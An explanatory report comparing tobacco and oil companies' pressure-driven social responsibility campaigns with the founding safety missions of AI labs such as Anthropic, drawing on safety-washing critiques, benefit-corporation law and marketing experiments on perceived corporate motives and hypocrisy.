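# Founding safety missions and responsibility adopted under pressure: tobacco, oil, ethical brands and AI labs

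## Two origins of corporate responsibility, and how a company can fall short of each

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does, or claims to do, for society beyond what law and profit require. It includes charitable gifts, cleaner production, sponsorship of the arts and public promises about how the company will behave. CSR overlaps with the pursuit of profit, because many executives think a company needs a good reputation to succeed commercially. Companies take up CSR under different circumstances, as the histories of the cigarette maker Philip Morris and the artificial intelligence (AI) developer Anthropic show.

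In November 1998, the large American tobacco companies signed a settlement with state attorneys general. Eleven months later, Philip Morris began an image campaign about its gifts to community organisations. In July 2000, one day after a punitive damages verdict in a Miami class action, it started another campaign with the slogan "Things are changing". These dates come from *Tobacco Companies’ Public Relations Efforts*, a chapter in a US National Cancer Institute monograph on tobacco and the media.

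Seven people left OpenAI, another AI developer, to start Anthropic in 2021. Former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said the founders felt that OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts played a part. In its own account, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says the founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, and were not confident that the change would go well.

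Reactive responsibility is CSR that a company takes up after people have publicly blamed it for harm. Philip Morris's campaigns are an example, and oil companies took up CSR in much the same way. A founding mission is a public purpose other than profit that founders state when they start a company, or soon after, and use to explain why it exists. Anthropic has one, and the cosmetics chain The Body Shop, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI also claimed a moral purpose early on. A mission-founded lab is an AI developer whose founders gave safety or public benefit as their reason for starting it.

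Both labels describe when a company took on responsibility, whatever its motives. An executive may feel real remorse after a lawsuit, and a founder may choose a noble purpose because it will attract staff and investors. But the timing does change how critics judge the company. A cigarette maker has no founding promise of public benefit to break, so critics compare its new claims with its present conduct. Critics of a company founded on a mission can also compare its present conduct with its founders' original aims.

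Many critics of the AI labs now think the labs fall short of both their founding safety missions and the responsibilities they adopted under pressure. These critics disagree about whether to call the gap washing, drift, compromise or simply a disagreement about what safety requires. They also disagree about whether the sincerity of a company's founders makes the gap harder or easier to expose. Exposing it here means making it publicly known and believed, whether or not consequences follow.

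### Greenwashing and safety-washing

Greenwashing, the older idea, is when a company presents itself or its products as kinder to the environment than they are. In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) gave the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. Chevron reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl took the figures from a book hostile to the company and warned that they might mislead, but confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. The American Prospect reported a similar imbalance at Philip Morris, which in 1999 spent more than $60 million on gifts and was running an image campaign that cost $100 million a year.

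On LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers post, Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" for the same behaviour in AI. (A commenter replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018.) Scholl had in mind a start-up that was training AI models to operate every software interface in the world and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence".

Safety-washing, broadly, means giving the public a better impression of a company's safety than its conduct supports. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on benchmarks that shares its title with Scholl's post, uses the word more narrowly to mean passing off gains in capability as gains in safety. Scores on some safety tests rise whenever a model becomes more capable in general, so a developer can report a higher score as progress on safety without having done anything specifically for safety. The paper lists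 public relations among the reasons developers might do this.

Neither sense requires an intention to deceive. Scholl thought the central cases of greenwashing involve deception, but he also discussed hotel bathroom signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed. He guessed that the signs do slightly more good than harm and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care, but he suspected that hotels would care less if water were cheaper. So a claim can mislead people even if its author means well and it does a little good.

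### Four explanations for one gap

Suppose a lab promises that outside experts will test every new model for a month before release, then releases one after four days. There are at least four possible explanations.

- Safety-washing, in its plainest form: the managers never meant to wait a month, and they kept the promise on the website because customers liked it.
- Mission drift, which is gradual movement of conduct away from a founding mission that nobody need have chosen or noticed: each launch lost a few days of testing to some deadline, until four were left.
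- Strategic compromise, which is knowingly giving up part of a mission in order to protect the rest of it: the directors cut the month short because they expected a careless rival to take the market while they waited.
- Sincere disagreement, a dispute between people who want safety and differ on what it requires: half the safety team thought four days with new tools worth more than a month with the old ones, and the other half thought the decision reckless.

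The idea of drift comes from the study of social enterprises, which try to solve social problems through trade. The usual example is microfinance lenders, which set out to make small loans to poor people, though some gradually moved towards larger loans and wealthier clients. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) extended the idea to organisations of every kind and defined drift as a break that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and what the public sees as central to it. This definition can include a deliberate change of course, so it covers some of what this report calls compromise. The paper also argued that drift is not always a failure, since an organisation that never changes its old pattern may not survive a change in its surroundings. Managers can respond to drift by adjusting the mission as well as the organisation's conduct. Facebook's leaders did some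 of each when, after criticism over privacy and elections, they announced a new mission statement and promised to do better.

Compromise is harder to identify at an AI lab, because the case for starting one may already contain a compromise. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* argues that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need frontier models to study either. It adds that building those models may hasten the arrival of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers working on systems far behind everyone else's. Anthropic described weighing these risks as a "balancing act". A critic who objects to the company building powerful AI is therefore objecting to its founding plan, not to a departure from it.

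One such critic is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* under the online name So8res (2026). Soares summarised the labs' defence as a claim that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He did not confidently reject this defence, but argued that anyone who relies on it takes on a heavier duty to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary, and that Anthropic's leaders have not lived up to that duty. If he is right, the company has fallen short of the compromise itself.

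People disagree about whether an AI lab is keeping its safety mission partly because they mean different things by "safety". Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the word has widened in AI to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. People who agree on the meaning can still disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. Anthropic's 2023 document described possibilities ranging from an optimistic case, in which existing techniques are already largely sufficient, to a pessimistic one, in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people and so nobody should build one. A lab that trains ever stronger models with great care is keeping its mission in the optimistic case but betraying it in the pessimistic one. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) took a similar view in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that opinions of the company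 depend on which of its actions people care about most and what they think would be sufficient.

These explanations can be true at the same time, because safety-washing concerns what the public believes and the other three concern how the conduct came about. Directors who announce a compromise have misled nobody. If they leave the old promise on the website instead, the public will think the company behaves better than it does, and the company is safety-washing whatever the directors' reasons were. Judging such a case therefore depends largely on what managers knew and when they told people.

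*The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter of November 2026 whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The charge of washing depends largely on the word "quietly", since a company could weaken a pledge openly. Anthropic rejects the accusation, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision.

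### Labs, nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A frontier AI lab develops the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, which takes a great deal of money. According to Anthropic, the computation used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s. Founders with a public purpose therefore have to raise large sums without giving funders control of that purpose, and they have tried different legal forms to do this.

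A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus to owners, but as a nonprofit parent it can control a company that makes profits for investors. OpenAI started as a nonprofit lab and later added a for-profit arm. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged at the trial of a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk that he had agreed with the original promise to benefit humanity free from any need for financial returns. Brockman also acknowledged that his stake in the for-profit arm may now be worth more than $20 billion.

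Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the particular public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets these rules, which apply to Anthropic because it is incorporated in Delaware. The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. A director meets the requirement by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Unlike American nonprofits, Anthropic does not have to file yearly public documents with the tax authority, as Willison (2026) pointed out.

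Only shareholders can sue over the balance, even if the company's conduct affects people outside it. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Nolan put Anthropic's market value in late November 2026 at close to $1 trillion. Two per cent of that would be about $20 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. Directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the law does not require them to publish the report.

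A company's stated purpose can be broad, and it can change. Willison found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, the purpose ends with "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It would be hard to show that any product launch broke either version. A company can also give up its public benefit status. According to a sustainability scholar writing in Fortune (2026), Allbirds, once known for sustainable shoes, announced a move into AI in April 2026 and planned to drop that status.

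### Sincerity and accuracy

People who argue about these companies often fail to distinguish whether the founders were sincere, whether the organisation is sincere today, and whether its claims are accurate. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The founders' departure from OpenAI is some evidence that they meant what they said about safety when they started Anthropic, though the personal conflicts make it less clear. Because a company has no mind of its own, Anthropic's sincerity today depends on whether the people who now make its decisions hold to that purpose when doing so is expensive. The seven founders' motives in 2021 are a poor guide to what a sales team hired last year will do. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but it now has more than 5,000 staff, and former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at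 times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

A claim's accuracy depends on the facts, whatever the motive of the person making it. American consumer law works on a similar principle. Under the test that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out in 1983 and restated in FTC (2016), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. The test does not require intent to deceive. An executive who honestly believes that a model is safe, and advertises it as safe when the tests covered only a third of its uses, could mislead people as much as one who lies.

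Sincerity may even help produce the gap. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (June 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. People who are sure that the world is better off with them in front can come to regard whatever keeps them there as part of the mission. This is a conjecture about psychology that an outsider would find hard to test, but it does not depend on anyone at the company being a hypocrite.

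A company can also tell the truth for selfish reasons. While Philip Morris was trying to rebuild its image in the early 2000s, it stated flatly in television commercials that smoking is dangerous and addictive, as the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris Image a Tough Sell* reported. In 2003 Marc Fritsch, the company's head of corporate communications, said it was giving smokers such information because this answered consumers' concerns, which was "good for long-term business".

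## Tobacco and oil companies that turned to responsibility under pressure

Philip Morris gave money to good causes long before it began to describe itself as responsible. In 1983 it put more than $3 million towards an exhibition of Vatican art in New York, according to *Tobacco Companies' Public Relations Efforts*. In *What Is Our Story?*, McDaniel and Malone (2015) used the company's internal documents to reconstruct how it described itself to staff. They found that in the early and mid-1990s it emphasised selling more than anyone else and winning in court. Geoff Bible, chief executive of the parent company, which also owned Kraft Foods and Miller Brewing, said, "If you're right, and you fight, you win!"

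### Philip Morris and the lawsuits

In 1994 Philip Morris's president, William Campbell, and six other tobacco executives told a congressional hearing that they believed cigarettes were not addictive. State governments soon began suing the companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. Mississippi sued first, and the Corporate Research Project's *Altria and Philip Morris International* quotes its attorney general's summary of the case: "you caused the health crisis; you pay for it." Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota won settlements worth billions of dollars. The Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 covered another 46 states and required the industry to pay $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*.

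Philip Morris had started to change course before that agreement. McDaniel and Malone found that by 1996 its managers were discussing how to reposition the company as responsible, which they thought essential for protecting profits and regaining credibility. Mike Szymanczyk, who took over the American cigarette business in late 1997, concluded from the states' lawsuits that the business was out of line with what society expected, according to *The Big Why*, an earlier study of the documents by McDaniel and Malone (2012). In October 1997 the company conceded to a Senate committee that smoking is addictive "under some definitions", and in April 1998 it set up a department to prevent youth smoking.

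The lawsuits may have sped up a change that some managers already wanted. In research presented to the American Public Health Association, Smith, Offen and Malone found that the company began considering its image as early as 1990.

Philip Morris put the cost of its October 1999 image campaign at $100 million and was about to acknowledge the scientific evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, California Healthline's *PHILIP MORRIS* reported at the time. A year later, Victor Han, a vice president at the company, explained the campaign in Hassell's (2000) newspaper column, *Philip Morris puts best face forward*. He said people had been getting all their information about the company from its critics, who "took over the floor of debate".

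Managers were just as direct in private, describing the programme in confidential documents as an effort "to change the public's perception of Philip Morris", according to *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns*. Most image campaigns have that aim, so the quotation alone does not show that the company was deceiving anyone. The spending and the youth programmes are better evidence of deception.

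### Gifts, advertisements and youth programmes

Critics often said that Philip Morris spent more on publicising its charity than on the charity itself. In *Philip Morris's Charitable Giving*, Texas congressman Doggett (2001) cited ABC television figures to tell the House of Representatives that the company had given away $115 million and spent $150 million advertising its donations. The American Prospect reported different figures, with $60 million a year going to charity and $100 million a year to publicising it.

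The $115 million figure for giving in 1999 seems to be the company's own, since CorpWatch's *Philip Morris* attributes it to the company. The lower figure may therefore leave out some gifts. The advertising campaign began only in October 1999, so comparing a full year of advertising with that year's donations is misleading. By the company's figure, the gifts slightly exceeded the announced $100 million for advertising. The critics' claim is plausible but cannot be settled from the published numbers. Those numbers do show that the two sums were of similar size, which is unusual for a charity programme. CorpWatch put the gifts at about 1.5% of profits, slightly above the average for an American corporation.

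Philip Morris still planned to spend 59% of its 2005 corporate responsibility budget on advertising, with $29.9 million for advertisements about preventing youth smoking and $24.4 million for advertisements about quitting, according to *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*. An advertisement that persuades a child not to smoke is a public service as well as publicity, so how to judge this spending depends largely on whether the advertisements worked and what the company wanted from them.

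In a 1991 document, Philip Morris listed the signs by which it would judge its youth programmes a success. Youth Today's *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs* (2002) quotes two of them: fewer laws "restricting or banning our sales" and the "passage of legislation favorable to the industry". Both concern legislation rather than how many children smoked. Philip Morris set up its youth department seven years later, and managers could have changed their minds in between. But *Tobacco Companies’ Public Relations Efforts* reports that spending on youth programmes tended to rise when lawsuits against the industry did, and company witnesses then cited the spending in court as proof that the companies were serious.

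The results were better for the company than for public health. The same chapter describes a randomised trial in which Henriksen and colleagues showed California teenagers different sets of advertisements. Those who watched youth-prevention advertisements from Philip Morris or its rival Lorillard were more sympathetic to the tobacco industry afterwards than those who watched a health foundation's anti-smoking advertisements or ones about drunk driving. For example, they agreed more often that cigarette companies get too much blame for young people smoking. A later review, *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, concluded that the industry's youth programmes either had no effect on youth smoking or increased it.

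Philip Morris also asked its employees how to reduce youth smoking, and offered $250 and a plaque for each idea it used. Between 1999 and 2002, employees sent in at least 180 ideas. The company rewarded three: sponsoring a television documentary about resilient children, advertising a school curriculum and sending leaflets to religious organisations. McDaniel and Malone found that it apparently rejected all the others, including several policies that public health campaigners also wanted. Managers marked most of the rejected ideas "currently out of scope", and the researchers could not find out why.

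### A task force that asked what the company was for

The same archive contains evidence that some people at Philip Morris took responsibility seriously. In late 2000 Szymanczyk asked a task force of 23 senior employees and outside consultants to work out what responsibility should mean for a cigarette company. He told them to "redefine the role of a corporation in American society". Over nine months, according to McDaniel and Malone, the members asked several times why the company existed and struggled to answer. They discussed apologising for the past and showing cigarette advertising only to adults who had already chosen to smoke, which would have meant no longer advertising in any magazine with young readers.

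Both ideas were dropped. A draft statement of principles promised that the company's actions would benefit future generations, but that promise was removed after employees and senior managers commented on it. The task force finally recommended work on second-hand smoke, cigarette litter and suppliers. Its members agreed with senior managers that the company's contribution to social value was "our return to shareholder", and the mission statement sent to staff in late 2001 did not mention social value. The notes seldom record who opposed an idea or why, but they show that the more expensive commitments tended to be dropped after senior managers had seen them.

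In November 2001 the parent company announced that it would rename itself Altria. It denied that it was distancing itself from tobacco and said that it had become more than a tobacco company. Smith and colleagues concluded from internal documents that the name change was part of a long-term strategy. Adweek reported on an internal memo showing that the image campaign had barely improved public opinion of the company, and by 2000 the company's own research ranked it among the least trusted corporations in the United States, according to *‘Public enemy no. 1’*.

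### BP moved early, then turned back

On 19 May 1997 John Browne, chief executive of the oil company BP, gave a speech at Stanford University that surprised his industry. Oil companies had long maintained that nobody had proved a link between their products and global warming. In *Climate Change Speech*, Browne (1997) said that most leading scientists now saw a human influence on the climate, and that companies should act without waiting for certainty. He said BP would control its own emissions, pay for research, help to conserve forests and expand its solar business to $1 billion in sales within a decade.

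Browne's speech is hard to describe as a reaction to pressure in the way that Philip Morris's campaign was. BP had no lawsuits to settle like those the states had brought against it, and none of BP's large rivals had taken a similar position. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry* quoted one industry figure as saying, "He's out of the church." Browne (2013) recalled in *A fractured future* that other chief executives had asked whether he had lost the plot, while some campaign groups had called the speech greenwash.

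But Browne did face pressure. The United Nations' climate panel had published its second report the year before, governments were due to negotiate in Kyoto that December, and some environmentalists wanted to abandon oil and gas altogether. Browne mentioned all of this in the speech. He also gave a commercial reason, saying that "when our customers are concerned, we'd better take notice". BP seems to have acted because it expected blame, before most of it arrived. This was a weaker kind of reaction than Philip Morris's, though an uncommitted company could have acted for the same reason.

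Browne also acknowledged the plan's limits. Alternative energy was "not instead of oil and gas", he said. "It is additional." He estimated that BP's operations emitted about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and that the total was about 95 million when the fuel it sold was included. BP's promise to control its own emissions therefore covered roughly a tenth of the total. BP kept that promise at first. Environmental Defense praised the company in *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases* for reaching its initial targets eight years early, though BP belonged to a climate partnership that Environmental Defense ran.

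In 2000 BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", which claimed much more than the speech had. A customer who had heard only the slogan could easily think the company was giving up oil, although its chief executive had plainly said it was not.

The investment figures do not support the slogan. Mei Li, Gregory Trencher and Jusen Asuka compared what BP, Shell, Chevron and ExxonMobil said and did between 2009 and 2020. In a summary of their study, Kyoto University (2022) reported that investment in renewable energy and clean electricity was insignificant compared with the companies' total capital spending. EcoWatch's *Clean Energy Claims by Big Oil Companies Don’t Match Their Actions* reported that BP's references to climate change rose from 22 to 326 over the same period. The study does not cover the years just after the rebrand, and it ends in 2020, when a later chief executive, Bernard Looney,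 announced BP's most ambitious turn towards low-carbon energy and began to shrink its fossil fuel business.

BP has since reversed that strategy. Its shares had lagged behind its rivals' for years, and in February 2025 the activist hedge fund Elliott Management took a stake. By the time Meg O'Neill became chief executive in April 2026, the company had already prioritised oil and gas again and cut its spending on renewables, as Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026) reported. In June O'Neill reorganised the company around oil and gas and moved solar and offshore wind into a technology unit, according to a Chinese-language article by Li Jia (2026). BP now plans to spend $10 billion a year on finding and producing oil and gas, according to the *Investor Bulletin* of ACCR, a shareholder campaign group. O'Neill is due to present a new strategy on 15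 December 2026.

In October 2026 BP warned that the retreat might force it to write down up to $4.5 billion, as Norman (2026) reported in *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*. A write-down that large suggests that BP had put substantial money into the changes it promised in 2020. Its managers appear to have followed whoever was pressing them hardest. They promised to change while customers and governments worried about the climate, then retreated when investors complained about returns.

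### Why outsiders could see the gap

Philip Morris and BP both sold harmful products before they claimed to be responsible, and both went on selling them. Critics could therefore point to the cigarettes, or to the share of BP's spending that still went into oil, without having to show that anybody was lying. Much of this information was already public. Li, Trencher and Asuka, for example, took their counts of climate language from company annual reports. Philip Morris's reputation also helped its critics, because several experiments have found that people who distrust a company tend to look for a selfish motive behind its good deeds. A lab founded to make AI safe has no older product of this kind for critics to set against its claims.

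Showing why a company acted is harder. For Philip Morris, the evidence came out through litigation, because the settlements required the tobacco companies to release their internal documents, an estimated 40 million pages according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. Without that release, the 1991 criteria and the task force's abandoned apology would probably have stayed private.

The archive has gaps, and McDaniel and Malone warned that companies may have destroyed or concealed some papers. They based their account of the task force on about 150 documents out of millions. They also favour phasing out the tobacco industry in its present form, which may have influenced what they emphasised. By 2000, Philip Morris's staff knew that outsiders might one day read their notes, and a company lawyer on the task force reviewed all its documents. If that made staff more careful, the frank remarks that remain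 are more believable.

Researchers have nothing on that scale for BP. They can measure how little of its money BP put into clean energy, but they can still only offer opinions on whether Browne meant the slogan as a goal or as advertising.

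## Experiments on how timing shapes belief in a company's motives

Outsiders rarely have the documents to prove why a company behaved well, but they judge its motives anyway. Attribution of motive is an observer's judgement of why a company did something, and marketing researchers often study it with experiments. They usually write a short article about a company, change a detail between groups of readers and ask everyone the same questions. They assign readers to the versions at random, so a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the changed detail.

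Groza, Pronschinske and Walker (2011), in *Perceived Organizational Motives and Consumer Responses to Proactive and Reactive CSR*, asked people about three kinds of motive.

- Values: the company believes in the cause. One statement on the questionnaire was "Their owners and employees believe in this cause".
- Strategy: the company expects to win customers, keep them or make more money.
- Stakeholder pressure: the company acts because its customers, society or other people with a stake in it expect it to.

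People can see all three motives in a single act. Marc Fritsch of Philip Morris admitted to both pressure and strategy when he said that warning smokers answered consumers' concerns and was good for business.

### Credit for acting early

In their first study, Groza and colleagues gave 115 American undergraduates an article about an invented company, Mayetta Food and Beverage Corp. Half read that Mayetta had voluntarily donated money to help fix an environmental problem. The other half read that Mayetta had caused the problem and was responding to it. The first version describes proactive CSR, which a company takes up before anyone has blamed it for harm.

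On a 7-point scale, the students rated the proactive company higher than the reactive one for both values-driven motives (4.78 against 3.10) and strategic motives (5.70 against 4.89). Students who gave higher ratings for either motive tended to like the company more, so they did not seem to mind that a company hoped to profit from a good deed.

For stakeholder pressure, the ratings were 4.31 for the proactive company and 4.60 for the reactive one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A second study with 271 students found a similar difference, 4.75 against 5.08, which was statistically significant in the larger sample. But the gap in ratings for values was much wider, at 5.19 against 2.91. People apparently suspect some outside pressure behind most corporate good works, and a company that acts late mainly loses their belief in its principles.

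In the two articles, the reactive company had done damage and the proactive one had not, so the gap combines the effects of acting late and of having caused harm. The two usually go together, since a company has little to react to until somebody blames it. But the results do not show that a company that had done no harm would lose as much by waiting. In a master's thesis, *Consumer Response to Proactive and Reactive Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Contributions*, Siddique (2022) also found in three experiments that people preferred proactive companies.

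People may like early companies because they think better of their motives, but they may also credit a company with better motives because they already like it. When Groza and colleagues held the ratings of values and strategy as motives constant, the proactive company's advantage in liking fell from 2.27 points to 1.12. This drop is consistent with either explanation, because the researchers randomly assigned the timing but could not randomly assign the students' beliefs about motives.

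The second study also varied the source, presenting the article to some students as a page from Mayetta's website and to others as a page from The New York Times. The gap in values between the proactive and reactive companies was about 2.6 points on the company's website and 2.0 in the newspaper. Most of the difference came from the reactive company, which students trusted less when the article came from its own website. The proactive company did about equally well either way. Moving the good deed from the students' home state to Malaysia made no significant difference.

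### When the company already has a bad name

A company with a poor reputation can look worse when it advertises its own good works. In *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities on Companies* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006), 128 undergraduates read about Zenet, an invented Belgian cigarette maker. Students who learned nothing about its good works rated it 3.27 out of 7 on average. Those who learned from its advertising that it supported cancer charities rated it 2.31. When an independent monitoring organisation reported the same support, the rating was 3.45, about the same as with no information.

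Zenet did better by supporting the environment, which has less to do with the harm cigarettes cause. Its rating was 3.46 when it advertised this support and 4.38 when the independent monitor reported it. Yoon and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a real oil company, Exxon, and 124 other students. The effects of the two causes reversed, so supporting environmental charities hurt Exxon when it advertised the support, while supporting cancer charities helped when a newspaper reported it. A donation looked least sincere when it addressed the harm the company's own business did, apparently because readers thought a company that really cared would change the business.

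In every version, whatever the cause and whoever reported it, students were nearly certain that the company wanted to improve its image, rating that motive above 6 out of 7 on average. The wish for a good reputation therefore does not explain well why some campaigns fail. Students' ratings of the companies varied with whether they thought the company also cared about the cause.

In a third experiment with 139 students, all but the control groups learned how much a company had spent on cancer charities and how much on advertising its support. Students who read that the cigarette maker gave $18.3 million and spent $2.1 million on the advertisements rated it 4.17 on average, compared with 3.27 among students who had not heard of the donation. When it gave $2.1 million and spent $18.3 million on the advertisements, the average rating was 1.63. Even an invented maker of nicotine patches, which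 the control group liked and rated 5.65, received only 4.21 when it spent more on advertising than on charity.

These results help explain why critics of Philip Morris focused so much on what it spent on advertising. They cannot show how people would have judged the company's actual spending, because it spent similar amounts on gifts and advertising, and Yoon and colleagues tested only ratios of about nine to one. The researchers acknowledged that real cases are often less clear-cut than their scenarios.

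### Claims that conduct contradicts

No scandal followed Mayetta's proactive donation, but Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) studied companies whose conduct contradicted their statements about their own responsibility. They varied whether the company made its statement before or after the conduct came to light, and measured how hypocritical people thought the company was. Hypocrisy in this research means roughly that a company claims to be something it is not.

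People judged the company most hypocritical when the statement came first, though a statement made afterwards also increased perceived hypocrisy. People who thought a company hypocritical then thought it less responsible and liked it less. Wagner and colleagues concluded that a statement about responsibility could do the company more harm than good.

This result is consistent with what Groza and colleagues found, although the two may look opposed. An early claim earns a company more credit than a late one if the company lives up to it, and harms the company more if it does not. A likely reason is that people can rely on a promise made before the conduct. They can take a promise made afterwards as a change of heart, even if they suspect that the company made it only under pressure.

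Wagner and colleagues also tested two ways of limiting the damage. Stating the policy in more abstract terms reduced the risk of speaking early, presumably because a vague policy is harder to contradict. Inoculation, which usually means exposing people to a weak form of the criticism they may hear later, reduced perceived hypocrisy whether the company spoke early or late.

The result on vague language suggests that an AI lab would risk less damage to its reputation by promising to benefit humanity than by promising to test every model for a month, although outsiders can check only the promise about testing. A lab that makes precise promises therefore takes a risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, and critics who punish only broken promises may encourage labs to make fewer precise promises.

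### Apologies and costly repairs

Neither set of experiments shows whether a company that breaks an early promise ends up worse off than one that never made it. Baghi and Antonetti (2026) came closer in *Is reactive corporate social responsibility such a bad idea?* by comparing brands known for responsibility with brands known for the quality of their products. They cite The Body Shop and the outdoor clothing company Patagonia as brands with long-standing commitments. Reports once linked Patagonia to a Sri Lankan factory where conditions were no better than in factories supplying fast-fashion brands. Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, responded by committing the company to pay for a daycare centre and a health programme in the community.

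Baghi and Antonetti ran three experiments in Italy. Participants read about a brand, then about its irresponsible behaviour, and finally about its response, which was either an apology or a social or environmental programme to make amends. The table gives participants' average ratings of the brand's benevolence, where higher numbers mean they thought it kinder.

| Brands in the experiment | Participants | Responsible brand, apology | Responsible brand, programme | Performance brand, apology | Performance brand, programme |
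|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sportswear brand | 300 | 2.68 | 4.76 | 3.83 | 3.69 |
| Two real outdoor brands | 280 | 2.19 | 3.99 | 3.17 | 3.04 |
| Invented clothing brand | 200 | 2.50 | 3.86 | 3.07 | 2.99 |

After an apology, people thought worse of the responsible brand than of the performance brand in all three experiments. They thought more highly of the responsible brand after a programme. The performance brand gained nothing by doing more than apologising.

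Spending money was therefore not enough to persuade people. A costly signal is an act that shows commitment because it would be too expensive for an uncommitted company to copy. By that reasoning, an expensive programme should have helped both kinds of brand. Participants seem to have judged the spending by the brand's past, and a company without a record of responsibility may have looked as if it was buying its way out of trouble.

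The length of that record probably matters too. Vanhamme and Grobben's 2009 research, which Baghi and Antonetti drew on, found that companies could use a long history of CSR more effectively than a short one to answer bad publicity. People were more sceptical of the short histories.

The programme did not have to match the brand's original cause. In the third experiment, a clothing brand known for environmental sustainability recovered by supporting workers' rights. But the experiments did not compare ratings of benevolence before and after the scandal, or include a brand that said nothing, so they cannot show how much of the lost goodwill the brands regained. Baghi and Antonetti also warned that customers of sustainable brands may differ from other customers.

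If these results hold for AI labs, a lab with a safety mission that breaks a promise should expect an apology to go badly. It would do better to take on an expense, such as delaying a release or paying for outside testing, and people might give it more credit for that than they would give an ordinary software company.

### Goodwill as insurance, and as a reason for attention

The management scholar Paul Godfrey argued that good works can act like insurance. When a company causes harm, people ask whether the harm was deliberate or careless, and a record of decent behaviour makes them more willing to believe it was an honest mistake. Eisingerich, Rubera and colleagues (2011) describe a related argument that goodwill helps companies "insulate themselves from scrutiny".

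Luo, Meier and Oberholzer-Gee (2012), in *No News Is Good News*, studied how newspapers reported bad news about real companies and concluded, by contrast, that a strong record of responsibility can be a liability. Companies with serious environmental problems in their past also attracted more coverage of their failings, so a company that wanted to avoid attention was safest with a record somewhere between the best and the worst.

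Both findings could be right, since Godfrey's argument concerns how people interpret bad news and Luo and colleagues studied whether newspapers print it. Journalists may be keener to report a respected company's failures, while readers may be slower to believe the worst of it. A good reputation would then help critics publicize a gap between the company's claims and its conduct, but make it harder for them to persuade people that its motives were bad.

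Goodwill also seems to protect a company better after some failures than others. *Corporate Social Irresponsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy* (2020) reports experiments in which people could see more hypocrisy when a company's misconduct was in the same area as its good works. A clothing company that plants trees may get the benefit of the doubt over a tax dispute, but probably not over a polluted river. An AI lab founded on a safety mission has most of its goodwill in safety, which is also where a failure would do the most damage.

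*Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) combined two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 companies and found that consumers bought less from companies that claimed to be responsible when they were not. The effect was larger outside stigmatised industries such as tobacco, perhaps because customers of a cigarette company expect little of it in the first place. The sales data cannot rule out other differences between hypocritical companies and the rest, but they do show that the effect appears in actual purchases as well as in questionnaire answers.

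### Why people dislike hypocrites

People seem to dislike hypocrites because they feel deceived, rather than because of inconsistency alone. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan and colleagues, 2017) argued that a person who condemns a wrong also signals that he or she does not commit it, and that a hypocrite's signal is false.

In one of five studies led by Jillian Jordan, people read about a character who illegally downloaded music. They thought worse of the character for condemning illegal downloads than for falsely denying having made any, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In another study, the character condemned the behaviour but admitted to it. People thought these "honest hypocrites" no worse than someone who did the same thing and said nothing. Jordan said the extent of this forgiveness "was striking to us".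 A final study showed that admitting to a wrong unrelated to the one condemned did not help.

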